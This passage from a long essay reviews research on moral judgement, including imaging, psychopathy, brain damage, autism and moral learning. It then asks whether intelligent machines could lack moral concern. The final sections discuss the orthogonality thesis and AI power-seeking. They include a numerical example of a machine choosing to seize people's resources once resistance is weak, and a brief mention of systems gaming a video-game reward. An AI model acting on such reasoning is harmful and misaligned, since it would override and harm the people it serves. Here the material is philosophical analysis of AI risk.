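Researchers can recover some of this detail by training an algorithm on the pattern of activity across many cubes. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of moral violations and breaches of convention. Moral violations of all kinds activated regions involved in theory of mind more than breaches of convention did. But the algorithm could also identify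 the kind of moral violation someone was judging, such as harm, unfairness or disloyalty.

This result fits moral foundations theory, which divides morality into several specialised systems, but does not establish the theory. An algorithm can also tell from a scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house, but that does not show that people need a separate kind of reasoning for houses. Political views influenced the responses, and Hopp and colleagues think social and moral experience shapes the patterns.

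Different moral violations may also share a pattern of brain activity. *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations* draws on scans of 151 people from several cultures. Activity spread across the brain predicted how wrong a person would rate an act, and the pattern partly overlapped with those for disgust and unpleasant feelings. This is the closest recent imaging has come to finding a distinctively moral signal. The pattern could reflect a process that produces judgements of wrongness, or the combined effect of general processes that usually work together when something seems wrong.

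Behaviour provides better evidence that moral judgement involves more than one process. Dungan and Young, in *Understanding the adaptive functions of morality from a cognitive psychological perspective*, point out that intention matters more when people judge harm than when they judge purity violations, such as breaking a food taboo. They suggest that rules about harm protect other people, so the offender's intention matters, while rules about purity protect oneself, and someone who eats contaminated food by accident is still contaminated. A single moral faculty that treated all violations alike would not produce this difference.

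The best-controlled evidence for separation comes from Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*. Earlier studies had often compared moral and non-moral tasks that differed in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of pictures in both tasks and asked either which showed the worse moral violation or which covered more of the background. They measured the difficulty of each choice as

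conflict = 100% − |rating of first picture − rating of second picture|

For example, if someone rated the violations at 80% and 30% for severity, the conflict was 50%. If they rated them at 80% and 75%, the conflict was 95%, because the two were hard to tell apart. For the perceptual choices, the researchers used the pictures' actual sizes instead of ratings.

The same mathematical model fitted both kinds of choice. In this *drift-diffusion model*, evidence x builds up in small steps:

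x ← x + vΔt + noise

Here Δt is a short time interval, and v is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the correct answer. The person chooses when x reaches a threshold. Greater conflict lowers v, so people take longer and make more mistakes. People who were cautious in moral choices also tended to be cautious when judging size, with a correlation of 0.54 between their thresholds.

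The scans looked quite different. Activity in the back of the right TPJ and in two areas of the prefrontal cortex increased with moral conflict. Conflict about size affected a neighbouring part of the TPJ and the visual cortex, and no region responded significantly to both. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people make the two kinds of choice by similar computations, but that the brain carries them out in fundamentally different ways.

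This result is evidence against the continuum thesis if "mechanism" means a place in the brain, but supports it if "mechanism" means a procedure, since different brain regions can follow the same procedure. The support is limited because drift-diffusion models fit many choices between two options. They also don't explain how people came to regard either violation as wrong, only how people compare the two. Judging the size of a picture also requires no thought about people, so the experiment cannot distinguish a system for morality from one for thinking about people in general.

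### May's argument for general inference

In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May argues that moral judgement depends on general abilities to infer what an action will cause, what someone intended and which rules apply.

His strongest evidence concerns intention. Liane Young and colleagues told participants about Grace, who puts a substance in her friend's coffee. Grace thinks it is sugar in some versions and poison in others, and she is sometimes wrong. The TPJ was most active when Grace thought she was poisoning her friend but had actually used sugar, so that only her intention made the act wrong. When Young and colleagues later disrupted the TPJ briefly with magnetic pulses, participants judged attempted harm less harshly. This is better evidence than a brain scan because it shows that the TPJ affects the judgement. People also use their ability to read intentions when they learn to dance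 with a partner or try to intimidate an opponent at football.

The evidence on the other two abilities is less direct. May suggests, based largely on studies of moral dilemmas, that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex might help calculate outcomes and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex might help apply rules.

His view is a form of *rationalism*, which holds that moral judgement depends on reasoning. Its rival, *sentimentalism*, holds that moral judgement depends on emotions such as compassion and indignation. Early brain studies seemed to favour sentimentalism because they repeatedly found activity in the amygdala and the vmPFC, which scientists then associated with emotion. They now think that both regions also help people learn and make many kinds of decisions.

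Feelings play a part even in recognising a face. People with Capgras syndrome can see that a woman looks exactly like their mother but, without the usual feeling of familiarity, conclude that she is an impostor. If feelings help us recognise faces as well as judge right and wrong, their presence in moral judgement does not set it apart from other thinking. May adds that full moral emotions often come after the judgement. Brain-wave recordings suggest that participants classified an act as immoral milliseconds before they classified it as disgusting.

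A sentimentalist could answer that feelings give moral judgements their element of value. May replies that a wildfire is bad without being morally wrong, so a moral judgement also needs something like a rule. This shows that value is not enough for a moral judgement, but not that it is unnecessary. May also counts fast, unconscious processes as inference, though he admits that neuroscience does not settle whether they are. The continuum thesis does not depend on which side is right, because it requires only that reasoning and feeling work together in moral judgement as they do elsewhere.

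May expects that an android with general abilities to infer what others think and feel, predict outcomes and recognise when rules are broken would learn to make moral judgements if it lived among social creatures. He thinks it would probably also need its own goals or desires, which general inference does not supply.

He also points out that researchers do not tend to find people who have lost only their moral judgement through brain damage, although some patients struggle to name fruit and vegetables after an injury or stroke but can still name animals. Psychopathy, damage to the frontal lobes and autism provide the closest tests. They are evidence about whether moral and other thinking share mechanisms, development and motivation, but they cannot show whether moral and factual questions are subject to the same standards of inquiry, because that depends on what justifies a belief.

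### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy are typically callous, deceitful and impulsive, and they often break the law. They look like people who know what is wrong and do not care. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants to find out how unusual their moral judgements are. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

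The studies also counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of unusual judgement, although many moral philosophers would approve of it. Someone might push the man off the footbridge because he cares about the five or because he doesn't mind killing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, covers research that separates these motives by varying both the rules and the consequences in each dilemma. People with more psychopathic traits were consistently less sensitive to moral rules. Some studies found that they were also less sensitive to consequences, which does not suggest that they care especially about the greater good.

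Psychopathy seems to affect conduct more clearly than judgement. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that students' psychopathic traits were related to what they said they would do in a dilemma, but not to their judgements about it. According to *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a set of meta-analyses, people with more psychopathic traits also cooperate less. But their moral views seem to differ from other people's too. In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more of these traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17) when asked what matters morally.

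Low intelligence does not explain this, since a 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found small deficits in planning and in resisting impulses. These deficits were associated with an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle, but not with personality and emotional traits such as boldness.

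Railton's suggestion that psychopathy may partly be a disorder of learning has some support. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* reports a study in which callous people learned less from painful punishments and their brains responded less to the pain. A child who hardly minds being punished would be slow to develop the aversion to pushing that Cushman's theory describes. But being sensitive to his own pain would not make him care when another child cries.

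May attributes psychopathy mainly to abnormal development of the amygdala and the vmPFC, but this part of his argument now looks weaker. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 studies of the inner frontal lobe, which includes the vmPFC. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% found no significant relationship with psychopathy, and the positive findings were scattered over many locations. Many of the studies may have been too small to detect a modest difference. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) did find unusual activity during moral tasks, including in the inner frontal lobe, but calls the findings preliminary.

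Psychopathy therefore counts mainly against the claim about motivation. People with psychopathy can have ordinary intelligence and nearly ordinary moral judgement yet show little concern for others. This would count less against the claim if their lack of concern turned out to result from a general difficulty in learning from unpleasant outcomes. Whether it would also count against the claim for non-human intelligent agents is a separate question.

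### Frontal damage in adults and children

When surgeons removed a brain tumour from Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, they damaged his frontal lobe, including part of the vmPFC. Afterwards he was still intelligent in many respects, but he could not manage his time or stick to a task, and he lost his job. Tammy Myers, who injured the same part of the brain in a motorcycle accident, often spends all day on the sofa because she cannot decide what to do next.

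Such patients usually give normal answers about how someone ought to act in a hypothetical situation. They have trouble deciding what to do themselves, even when choosing apples in a supermarket. However, they are more willing than other people to approve of killing one person to save several.

The same injury disrupts both moral and everyday decisions, which supports the idea that they share mechanisms. It also gives some support to the claim about shared motivation, because these patients have trouble acting on any of their values, moral or not, even though they are not callous.

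Injuries in early childhood have different effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings, and their basic intellectual abilities were normal. But they lied and stole, showed little remorse and did not improve when punished. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, focusing mostly on avoiding punishment, as in Kohlberg's first stage.

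In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared patients whose vmPFC was damaged during childhood or adolescence with others whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood. Those injured early were more likely to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for personal gain. Those injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

The comparison suggests that people need the vmPFC to *acquire* moral knowledge but can keep much of it if they lose the region later, whereas damage at any age should remove the knowledge if the vmPFC stored it. This supports the developmental claim, especially as Anderson's two patients also failed to learn from losses in a gambling game that had nothing to do with morality. A nativist could answer that early damage stops an inborn moral faculty from maturing, but would then have to explain the gambling result. The evidence is limited because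 few people have such injuries, and early damage can also affect how the rest of the brain develops.

### Autism

Autistic people often have difficulty working out what others are thinking, although many pass standard tests of theory of mind. If moral judgement uses this ability, autistic people should differ from non-autistic people in some moral judgements but not in others.

In 2011 Joseph Moran and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to judge stories like the one about Grace. The autistic participants had done as well as other people on a false-belief test, and the two groups gave similar judgments of intentional and attempted harm. But the autistic group judged accidental harm more harshly, giving less weight to the person's innocent belief. Two years later, Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues found that patterns of activity in the right TPJ distinguished intentional from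 accidental harm in non-autistic adults but not in autistic adults.

This supports shared mechanisms, because the judgements that changed depend heavily on understanding someone's beliefs. But Moran's participants could identify a false belief when asked directly, so they may have had difficulty combining that belief with a bad outcome. Young children who blame a well-meaning helper may have the same difficulty, or they may not understand the false belief.

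Other parts of moral judgement develop without a typical theory of mind. In 1996 James Blair found that autistic children, including those who failed false-belief tests, distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. This counts against the strongest version of the developmental claim, that children can make moral distinctions only after they develop theory of mind. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which only some moral distinctions depend on theory of mind, since a child can see that hitting makes someone cry without working out what either person believes.

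Concern for others does not seem to follow simply from understanding their minds. Many autistic people who find it hard to tell what others are thinking are still upset by other people's suffering and want to help, whereas people with psychopathy can often read others well enough to charm and exploit them.

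## Does moral learning track what is right or only what is approved?

Any learner needs a way to find out that it has made a mistake. A girl who wrongly believes the ice on a pond will hold her finds out when she steps on it, whatever her friends believe. If she wrongly believes it is fine to mock a classmate, a teacher may scold her, but in a school where everyone laughs along she may never find out. If approval is her only feedback, she will end up with the morality of the people around her.

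Heyes describes how a Hindu child might learn to bow to elders by watching others. The child may guess that people bow to anyone bigger, then drop the guess after seeing an adult bow to someone small. This corrects a mistake about what people do but gives the child no information about whether elders deserve more deference than anyone else.

People learn customs by general processes too, so the continuum thesis could be right about mechanisms even if moral learning tracked only custom. The claim that moral questions can be held to the same standards of inquiry as factual ones is more vulnerable, because it is true only if something besides disapproval can reveal a moral mistake.

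### The lawyer and the siblings

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that moral intuitions are products of a flexible learning system rather than automatic reactions. This system keeps updating its picture of what is good or bad about a situation, so someone with wide experience of people can sense something true before she can explain it.

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) retells Railton's example of a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is strong, but she increasingly feels that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, which the jurors find cold, speaks from the heart and wins. Years in court have taught her more than she can put into words.

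Railton also discusses Jonathan Haidt's story of an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people call this wrong, and many still do after failing to find a reason that fits the story. Haidt concluded that they were rationalising a flash of disgust. Railton imagines that the siblings had instead played Russian roulette and both survived. That would still clearly be wrong, because they took a terrible risk for fun. People who condemn the incest may likewise be responding to a risk to the siblings and their relationship.

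### Greene's rats

Greene agrees that learning can produce subtle intuitions, but he thinks good intuitions require both a representative sample of cases and feedback that matches what the learner ultimately values. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba.

Greene's best example comes from experiments in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then feed the rat until it is full and return it to the apparatus, where it may keep pressing the lever but leave the food untouched. Greene imagines three philosophical rats doing this. One says it has a duty to press, and another says a virtuous rat would press. The third notices that pressing does no good and, a little uneasily, stops. Greene thinks people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge are like the first two rats,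 because their learned aversion to shoving persists even in a story where shoving saves lives.

Greene also imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it cannot detect. The feedback itself misleads this rat, because every tasty meal reinforces its mistake. Learning from approval in an unjust society carries the same danger.

He then changes the ending of Railton's trial. The lawyer's client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and the prosecutor, who reads the jury even better than she does, plays on the jurors' prejudices without openly mentioning race. They convict an innocent man. Both lawyers have well-trained intuitions about what will move a jury, and in Railton's version that skill happens to serve justice. This is a strong objection to the lawyer example. It has less force against the sibling example, because the danger the siblings ran does not depend on anyone's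 opinion. Greene himself accepts that evolution and culture have had plenty of evidence about incest.

Greene thinks that how far people should trust their intuitions depends on what they use them for. Intuitions usually work well for getting along within a group, where people have long practised balancing their own interests against those of others. They work much worse for settling disputes between groups, because a sensitive learner picks up whatever her own side rewards. In some communities, believing in climate change makes people unpopular, so they can learn the local view even on a question of fact. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, another reply to Railton, concludes that philosophers who rely on an intuition in an argument must give readers a reason to trust it.

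Railton accepts that learning is only as good as the experience behind it. He notes that by about the age of six, children have implicit biases that tend to favour high-status groups, even when they belong to a low-status group themselves. Learning from a skewed society can explain this pattern, while loyalty to one's own group cannot. He thinks the remedy is better experience, and cites evidence that contact reduces bias most effectively when people from different groups work together towards a shared goal. He also points to the rapid change in attitudes towards gay people. Greene replies that this case may be unusual, because hostile families regularly have gay children, whereas a racist white couple will not unexpectedly have a Black child and can avoid the contact that would correct their prejudice.

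Greene proposes reasoning explicitly about consequences whenever intuition lacks the right training. This leads him towards *consequentialism*, the view that only consequences ultimately make acts right or wrong. But reasoning about consequences requires a goal, and Greene admits that his view rests on basic claims of value, such as that happiness is good. If the goal is bad, better reasoning only helps an agent reach it sooner, as a good map of a maze would help a rat reach poison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Selim Berker objects that the science contributes nothing to Greene's case against rival theories. In Berker's view, Greene needs a further premise to get from facts about the brain to a moral conclusion, and any plausible one turns out to rely on ordinary moral argument.

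### Norms that spread

Heyes thinks people learn their morality partly from one another. If so, morality is open to cultural selection, and the norms that people copy most will spread, as cognitive gadgets do. Heyes does not say so, but this selection could favour worse norms. A norm can spread because it suits powerful people or helps one group defeat another.

Heyes describes a 2015 study in which Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes tried to explain why four-year-olds feel more obliged to help, and to avoid harming, members of their own group than outsiders. They listened to parents discussing a picture book with their children. Parents were equally likely to say that people should help either group, but they mentioned fairness more often when talking about the child's own group, probably without realising it. Children could pick up a bias in this way without anyone considering whether it was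 justified.

Behavior learned through approval can also persist after the approval stops. Rats and pigeons rewarded only occasionally for a behavior keep it up longer once the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. Heyes uses this to explain how a girl whose father praises her for sharing might go on sharing when he is away, but the same process could preserve a cruel habit.

Cultural selection is better at removing mistakes that harm the people who make them. People who prepare bitter manioc badly poison themselves and their families, so bad recipes tend to die out. Slavery can persist because the suffering falls on the enslaved, while slaveholders may grow rich.

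### Building today's morality into machines

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, apply a similar worry to machines that make moral decisions or give moral advice. People prefer machines whose moral judgements match their own, so companies have good reason to build in the values most users already hold. But moral progress usually starts with a minority that wins over everyone else. If people consult machines when they might have listened to reformers, the reformers lose part of their audience.

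Kenward and Sinclair compare this with English employment law, which still contains rules designed for masters and servants. They also cite studies of non-religious Jews who ask rabbis to make difficult medical decisions for them, as evidence that people will hand over moral choices to an authority.

Engineers could try to build in better values than the current consensus, but Kenward and Sinclair see two difficulties. A small group of engineers would choose which progressive values to promote, without even the limited democratic legitimacy that comes from reflecting what most people think. Users might also reject the result, because people often resent those who seem to claim the moral high ground and discount the opinions of outsiders.

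Kenward and Sinclair offer only a minimal test of progress, to avoid choosing a complete set of values themselves. A change in values counts as progress if it leads people to behave in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering much less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They think present values are inadequate for dealing with climate change. Many Europeans say they care a great deal about the environment but do little to protect it, and a machine that reflected their behaviour could reassure them that they were doing enough.

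Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that they had little direct evidence, since few machines made moral decisions in 2021. They base their prediction of a backlash mainly on how people react to one another. The risk also depends on how often engineers update the machines. A system regularly retrained on current opinion would follow social change instead of blocking it, but would still lag behind reformers.

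### What could have shown that slavery was wrong?

During the nineteenth century, people almost everywhere came to believe that nobody may be enslaved. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know this was moral learning, and not just a change of opinion, without assuming our present view is correct. One way to approach her question is to imagine a slaveholder's daughter in eighteenth-century Jamaica who can learn from only one kind of feedback.

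A child in a slaveholding community who learned only from the approval of her family and neighbours would conclude that slavery was normal and that helping an enslaved person escape was theft. Her beliefs would match those of the adults she respected, so she would see no sign of a mistake.

If she learned only from harm, she could tell from seeing a whipping that something was wrong, provided that the victim's pain mattered to her. But she might decide that slaves only needed kinder owners. She would also have to weigh the suffering of enslaved people against the comfort of people like her parents. Greene suggests testing this by asking people whether they would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that slavery causes far more misery than happiness. The test works because it makes people count both lives equally, which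 a slave society teaches its children not to do.

Inconsistency could also alert her. If she believed in the Golden Rule, that she should treat others as she would want to be treated, she could not easily defend owning people. She could resolve the conflict by opposing slavery, or by deciding that Black people were too different from her for the rule to apply. In a study of the American abolitionist movement, Anderson (2015) finds that appeals to the rule were largely ineffective against biases rooted in racism and inequality. People can also miss their own inconsistencies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2008 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz in which people judged the same dilemma differently depending on whether they imagined themselves or someone else in it.

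She could have learned more from the objections of enslaved people, including that people mind being owned as well as being whipped. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour after abolition. Freed people's challenges to the terms helped shape what their societies understood by freedom. Former owners could not have reached that understanding just by asking themselves what would hurt.

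Objections are not a complete guide either. Slaveholders objected to losing what they regarded as property, so the girl would need a way to decide which objections were justified. Animals and people not yet born cannot voice objections at all.

The harm of slavery and objections to it were also present long before most people concluded that it was wrong. According to the historian Christopher Brown, interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, enslaved people in many civilisations periodically attacked slavery, yet no lasting moral campaign against it existed until the British abolitionist movement of the 1700s. Those with the power to act on this evidence could ignore it. A slaveholder could do so and stay rich until he died, whereas someone who ignores thin ice falls through it.

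Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their minds because they reduced their biases or tried new ways of living, that is a reason to think the result was progress. She thinks people are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can take part. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) adds that settling the question of slavery took many kinds of people, and action as well as debate.

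Her proposal still relies on some moral assumptions. Anyone who calls a debate less biased because enslaved people took part must already think that their views count, which many defenders of slavery denied. But this assumes less than starting from the conclusion that slavery is wrong, and her proposal can be applied to unsettled questions.

### With and without moral facts

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On their view, the girl in Jamaica was mistaken even if everyone she knew agreed with her, and the suffering and objections of enslaved people were evidence of her mistake. Moral intuitions would then be like scientific instruments, which can be faulty.

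The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Participants preferred the certain option by three to one. When the researchers described the certain option as letting 400 people die, the preference almost exactly reversed. The wording makes no moral difference, so at least some of these judgements must be unreliable.

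Scientists can check a thermometer against other thermometers, while people can check a moral intuition only against other moral judgements. Moral realists can answer that scientists also have to rely on some observations to test others. But realists still need to explain how moral facts influence our intuitions the way temperature influences a thermometer.

*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral facts of this kind. Some think a moral belief is mistaken when it does not fit the person's other beliefs and commitments. They can say that a slaveholder who accepted the Golden Rule was wrong by her own standards, but they have more difficulty faulting a perfectly consistent racist. Anyone who thinks "right" means "approved by one's society" faces a worse problem, because the first abolitionists would then have been wrong until their society came to approve of abolition. Other anti-realists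 can condemn slavery by their own standards, even in societies that approved of it, without claiming that those standards describe a fact.

The claim that moral and factual inquiry share standards therefore does not depend on moral realism. Anti-realists can also insist on consistency, accurate information and a hearing for everyone affected. They would say these standards produce a morality people have better reason to accept, while realists would say the standards bring people closer to the truth.

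## Can an intelligent agent lack moral concern?

The slaveholder's daughter in Jamaica could have understood how much enslaved people suffered, what they objected to and why her parents were violating the Golden Rule, and still not have cared. The same could be true of a machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that even a machine far more intelligent than any human might have no moral concern at all, but Railton thinks moral sensitivity may be hard to separate from intelligence.

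### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ..." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom imagines machines that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal, which would be as useful for counting sand as for practising medicine.

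He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom finds support in Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman who believes a bridge is about to collapse will keep off it only if she also wants to stay alive. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact about what is good for people and still not want to bring it about. Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have some other desire strong enough to override any belief that motivates by itself, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. Its mind might even be so unlike ours that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

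Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives AIXI as an example of an intelligent agent that could lack moral concern. AIXI is a mathematical design for an ideal agent that would pursue whatever reward its designer chose, although no real computer could run it. Armstrong also uses the example of a chess computer to suggest that getting better at chess would not lead it to start feeding the hungry.

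The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond ours) any particular goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws from the thesis the cautious conclusion that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or about what is morally good. This could be true even if nearly all capable systems turned out to be kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then use it to suggest that hostile AI is likely, which does not follow.

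### Why morality might come with intelligence

If morality were an extra set of principles that engineers added to a finished intelligence, they could also take it out again and leave the intelligence intact. Railton argues that the two may be too closely connected for that:

1. Human general intelligence is largely social. People solve hard problems using languages, techniques and knowledge that nobody could have produced alone.
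2. To learn from others, people have to trust them and cooperate with them before they have proof that this is wise, and then adjust their trust in the light of experience.
3. They also need to represent what others want and believe from those people's own standpoint.
4. People use these same abilities and dispositions to notice and respond to ethical features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness.
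5. So removing this responsiveness from a generally intelligent agent would probably damage its intelligence as well.

Railton reports that human two-year-olds solve problems on their own about as well as chimpanzees of the same age. But the children spontaneously join in tasks in which each person has to play a part, and then share the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees do not do. He thinks the languages and cultures that grew out of this kind of cooperation explain why humans have spread over the planet while chimpanzees may disappear from the wild.

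Railton's argument about trust begins with the senses. A baby cannot check whether her eyes are reliable without using them, so she has to start by relying on them. She then forms expectations, some of which turn out wrong, and learns when to be careful. The same applies to trusting people. If she refused to rely on any adult until she had proof that adults were reliable, she would never have the experiences that could prove it. He calls this trust *default* because she starts with it, and *defeasible* because experience can overturn it.

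The need for accurate predictions also pushes children to see things from other people's standpoint. A baby may begin by using her own mind as a guide to everyone else's, but if she goes on assuming that everyone shares her tastes, she will keep making bad predictions. Railton compares this with how foraging animals map where things are in relation to each other, as well as in relation to the animal.

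None of this requires a machine to have feelings. Companies and governments make and keep agreements without feelings. Railton thinks a machine could respond to ethical features if it modelled people's goals and gave those goals weight for their own sake.

Bostrom and Railton could both be right. Railton's argument suggests that an immoral superintelligence is unlikely, but, as Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. According to Dung, proving that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals would refute the orthogonality thesis. In Railton's argument, the best candidates for such goals are default trust and cooperation, so what the argument implies about moral concern depends largely on whether they involve any concern for others.

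### Knowing what others want

The need for accurate predictions explains why an intelligent agent would model other people's goals, but not why it would give those goals any weight. In the utility function that Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum use, another person's welfare and the weight the agent gives it are separate quantities. Suppose Ann correctly estimates that taking Ben's bicycle would reduce his welfare by 6 units and increase hers by 2. If she gives his welfare a weight of 0.5, taking the bicycle would change her utility by 2 − 3 = −1, so she leaves it alone. If the weight is 0, she takes it, even though her estimate of Ben's loss is still correct. A good swindler needs to understand his victim's point of view, and a torturer may understand his victim very well and place a positive value on the victim's suffering.

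Trust alone does not close this gap, because a learner who has to trust other people need not be trustworthy herself. Railton answers that people stop helping those who give nothing back, so lasting cooperation has to be mutual. He cites game theory work showing that a disposition to cooperate first and then reciprocate can spread through a population and withstand more opportunistic strategies. But someone can return favours purely out of self-interest, as when a burglar always pays his lookout because he will need him next week.

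Bostrom describes how a self-interested agent, which may lose good deals if possible partners suspect it will break its word, could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. It would then keep its promises even when it would gain more by breaking them. This is the best route from cooperation to a moral motive, but the motive would cover only people to whom the agent has promised something, and the agent would adopt it only if it needed partners.

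### Exploiters and the powerful

Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting other people's trust. He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. In trust games, manipulative people tend to choose the strategy that economists call rational, but this is not the usual disposition in any known human society, and the communities that work together best depart from it the most. He also imagines self-driving cars that pool their data and learn to drive safely in far more situations than cars that each keep their data for their own advantage.

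This is a good reason to think a society of exploiters would learn slowly, but a weaker reason to think any single exploiter must be unintelligent. Railton's conclusion concerns what engineers could remove from a single system. A machine could learn from what a cooperative community has written down without contributing anything itself. Agents can also cooperate within a group while disregarding the interests of outsiders. Slaveholders traded with one another and upheld one another's contracts, and cars that shared all their data could still treat cyclists as mere obstacles. Railton also cites cognitive deficits in people with psychopathy, but the overall link between psychopathy and intelligence is very weak.

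Cooperation also benefits an agent least when the agent is powerful enough to do without it. Suppose a machine can gain 60 units by trading with people, or 100 by seizing everything they have, minus what it loses to their resistance. If it would lose 80, seizure leaves it with only 20, so it trades. If it becomes so strong that it would lose only 10, seizure leaves it with 90. It understands people no less than before, but it no longer has a selfish reason to treat them well. If seizure would leave people 100 units worse off than trade, the machine would keep trading only if it gave their welfare more than 0.3 times the weight it gave its own.

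Railton thinks people would be "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", even to a superintelligence. He argues that in the long run a society that shares its efforts and listens to different points of view will probably know more and adapt faster than one in which a few dominate the rest. He says this is speculation. The argument also assumes that people would have something to offer that the machine could not get more easily elsewhere, perhaps from other machines.

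He adds that the only protection against a domineering AI is a strong community of cooperating people and machines. In the example, such a community would ensure that a machine always had a lot to lose from resistance, giving it a reason to behave well whether or not it cared about anyone.

### Are humans a special case?

Railton says that much of his argument depends on how groups of agents work in general, not on the details of human psychology. That seems right for the game theory, but the game theory only supports returning favours. Most of his evidence for concern beyond this, such as toddlers helping strangers without reward, comes from humans.

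Bostrom warns against generalising from human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but he thinks their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, and their brains are nearly identical. Intelligent aliens would also have evolved, so they might share some of our motives, such as concern about food, injury or their offspring. Those from a social species might also resent freeloaders and worry about their reputations. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

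*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". If so, intelligence may never develop in an agent that cares about nothing. But an agent can care about something without caring about others. A tiger's learning serves its own needs, which do not include the welfare of deer. The objection also applies most directly to evolved minds.

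Dung suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in humans. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, and the same methods work for almost any reward they choose, including silly ones. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles instead of playing as its designers intended. But nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from just any reward. If only certain rewards could produce such broad abilities, intelligence would place some limits on goals. Those limits would support Railton's view only if they favoured concern for others.

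### Does reason supply the motive?

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection to Bostrom in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, based on the ability to reflect on goals. They accept his thesis for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. But people who worry about superintelligence usually mean *general* intelligence, which covers everything humans can do, including reflecting on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of a life and stop, so Müller and Cannon would expect a superintelligence to be able to do the same. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go-playing machine could think of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning but could not think that killing everyone would be bad.

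Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could consider changing its goal, but would need some standard for comparing the alternatives. If it wants only to make paperclips, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and will nearly always keep the goal it has. He describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip-maker devotes itself to preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The paperclip-maker would agree, but only because agreeing leads to more paperclips.

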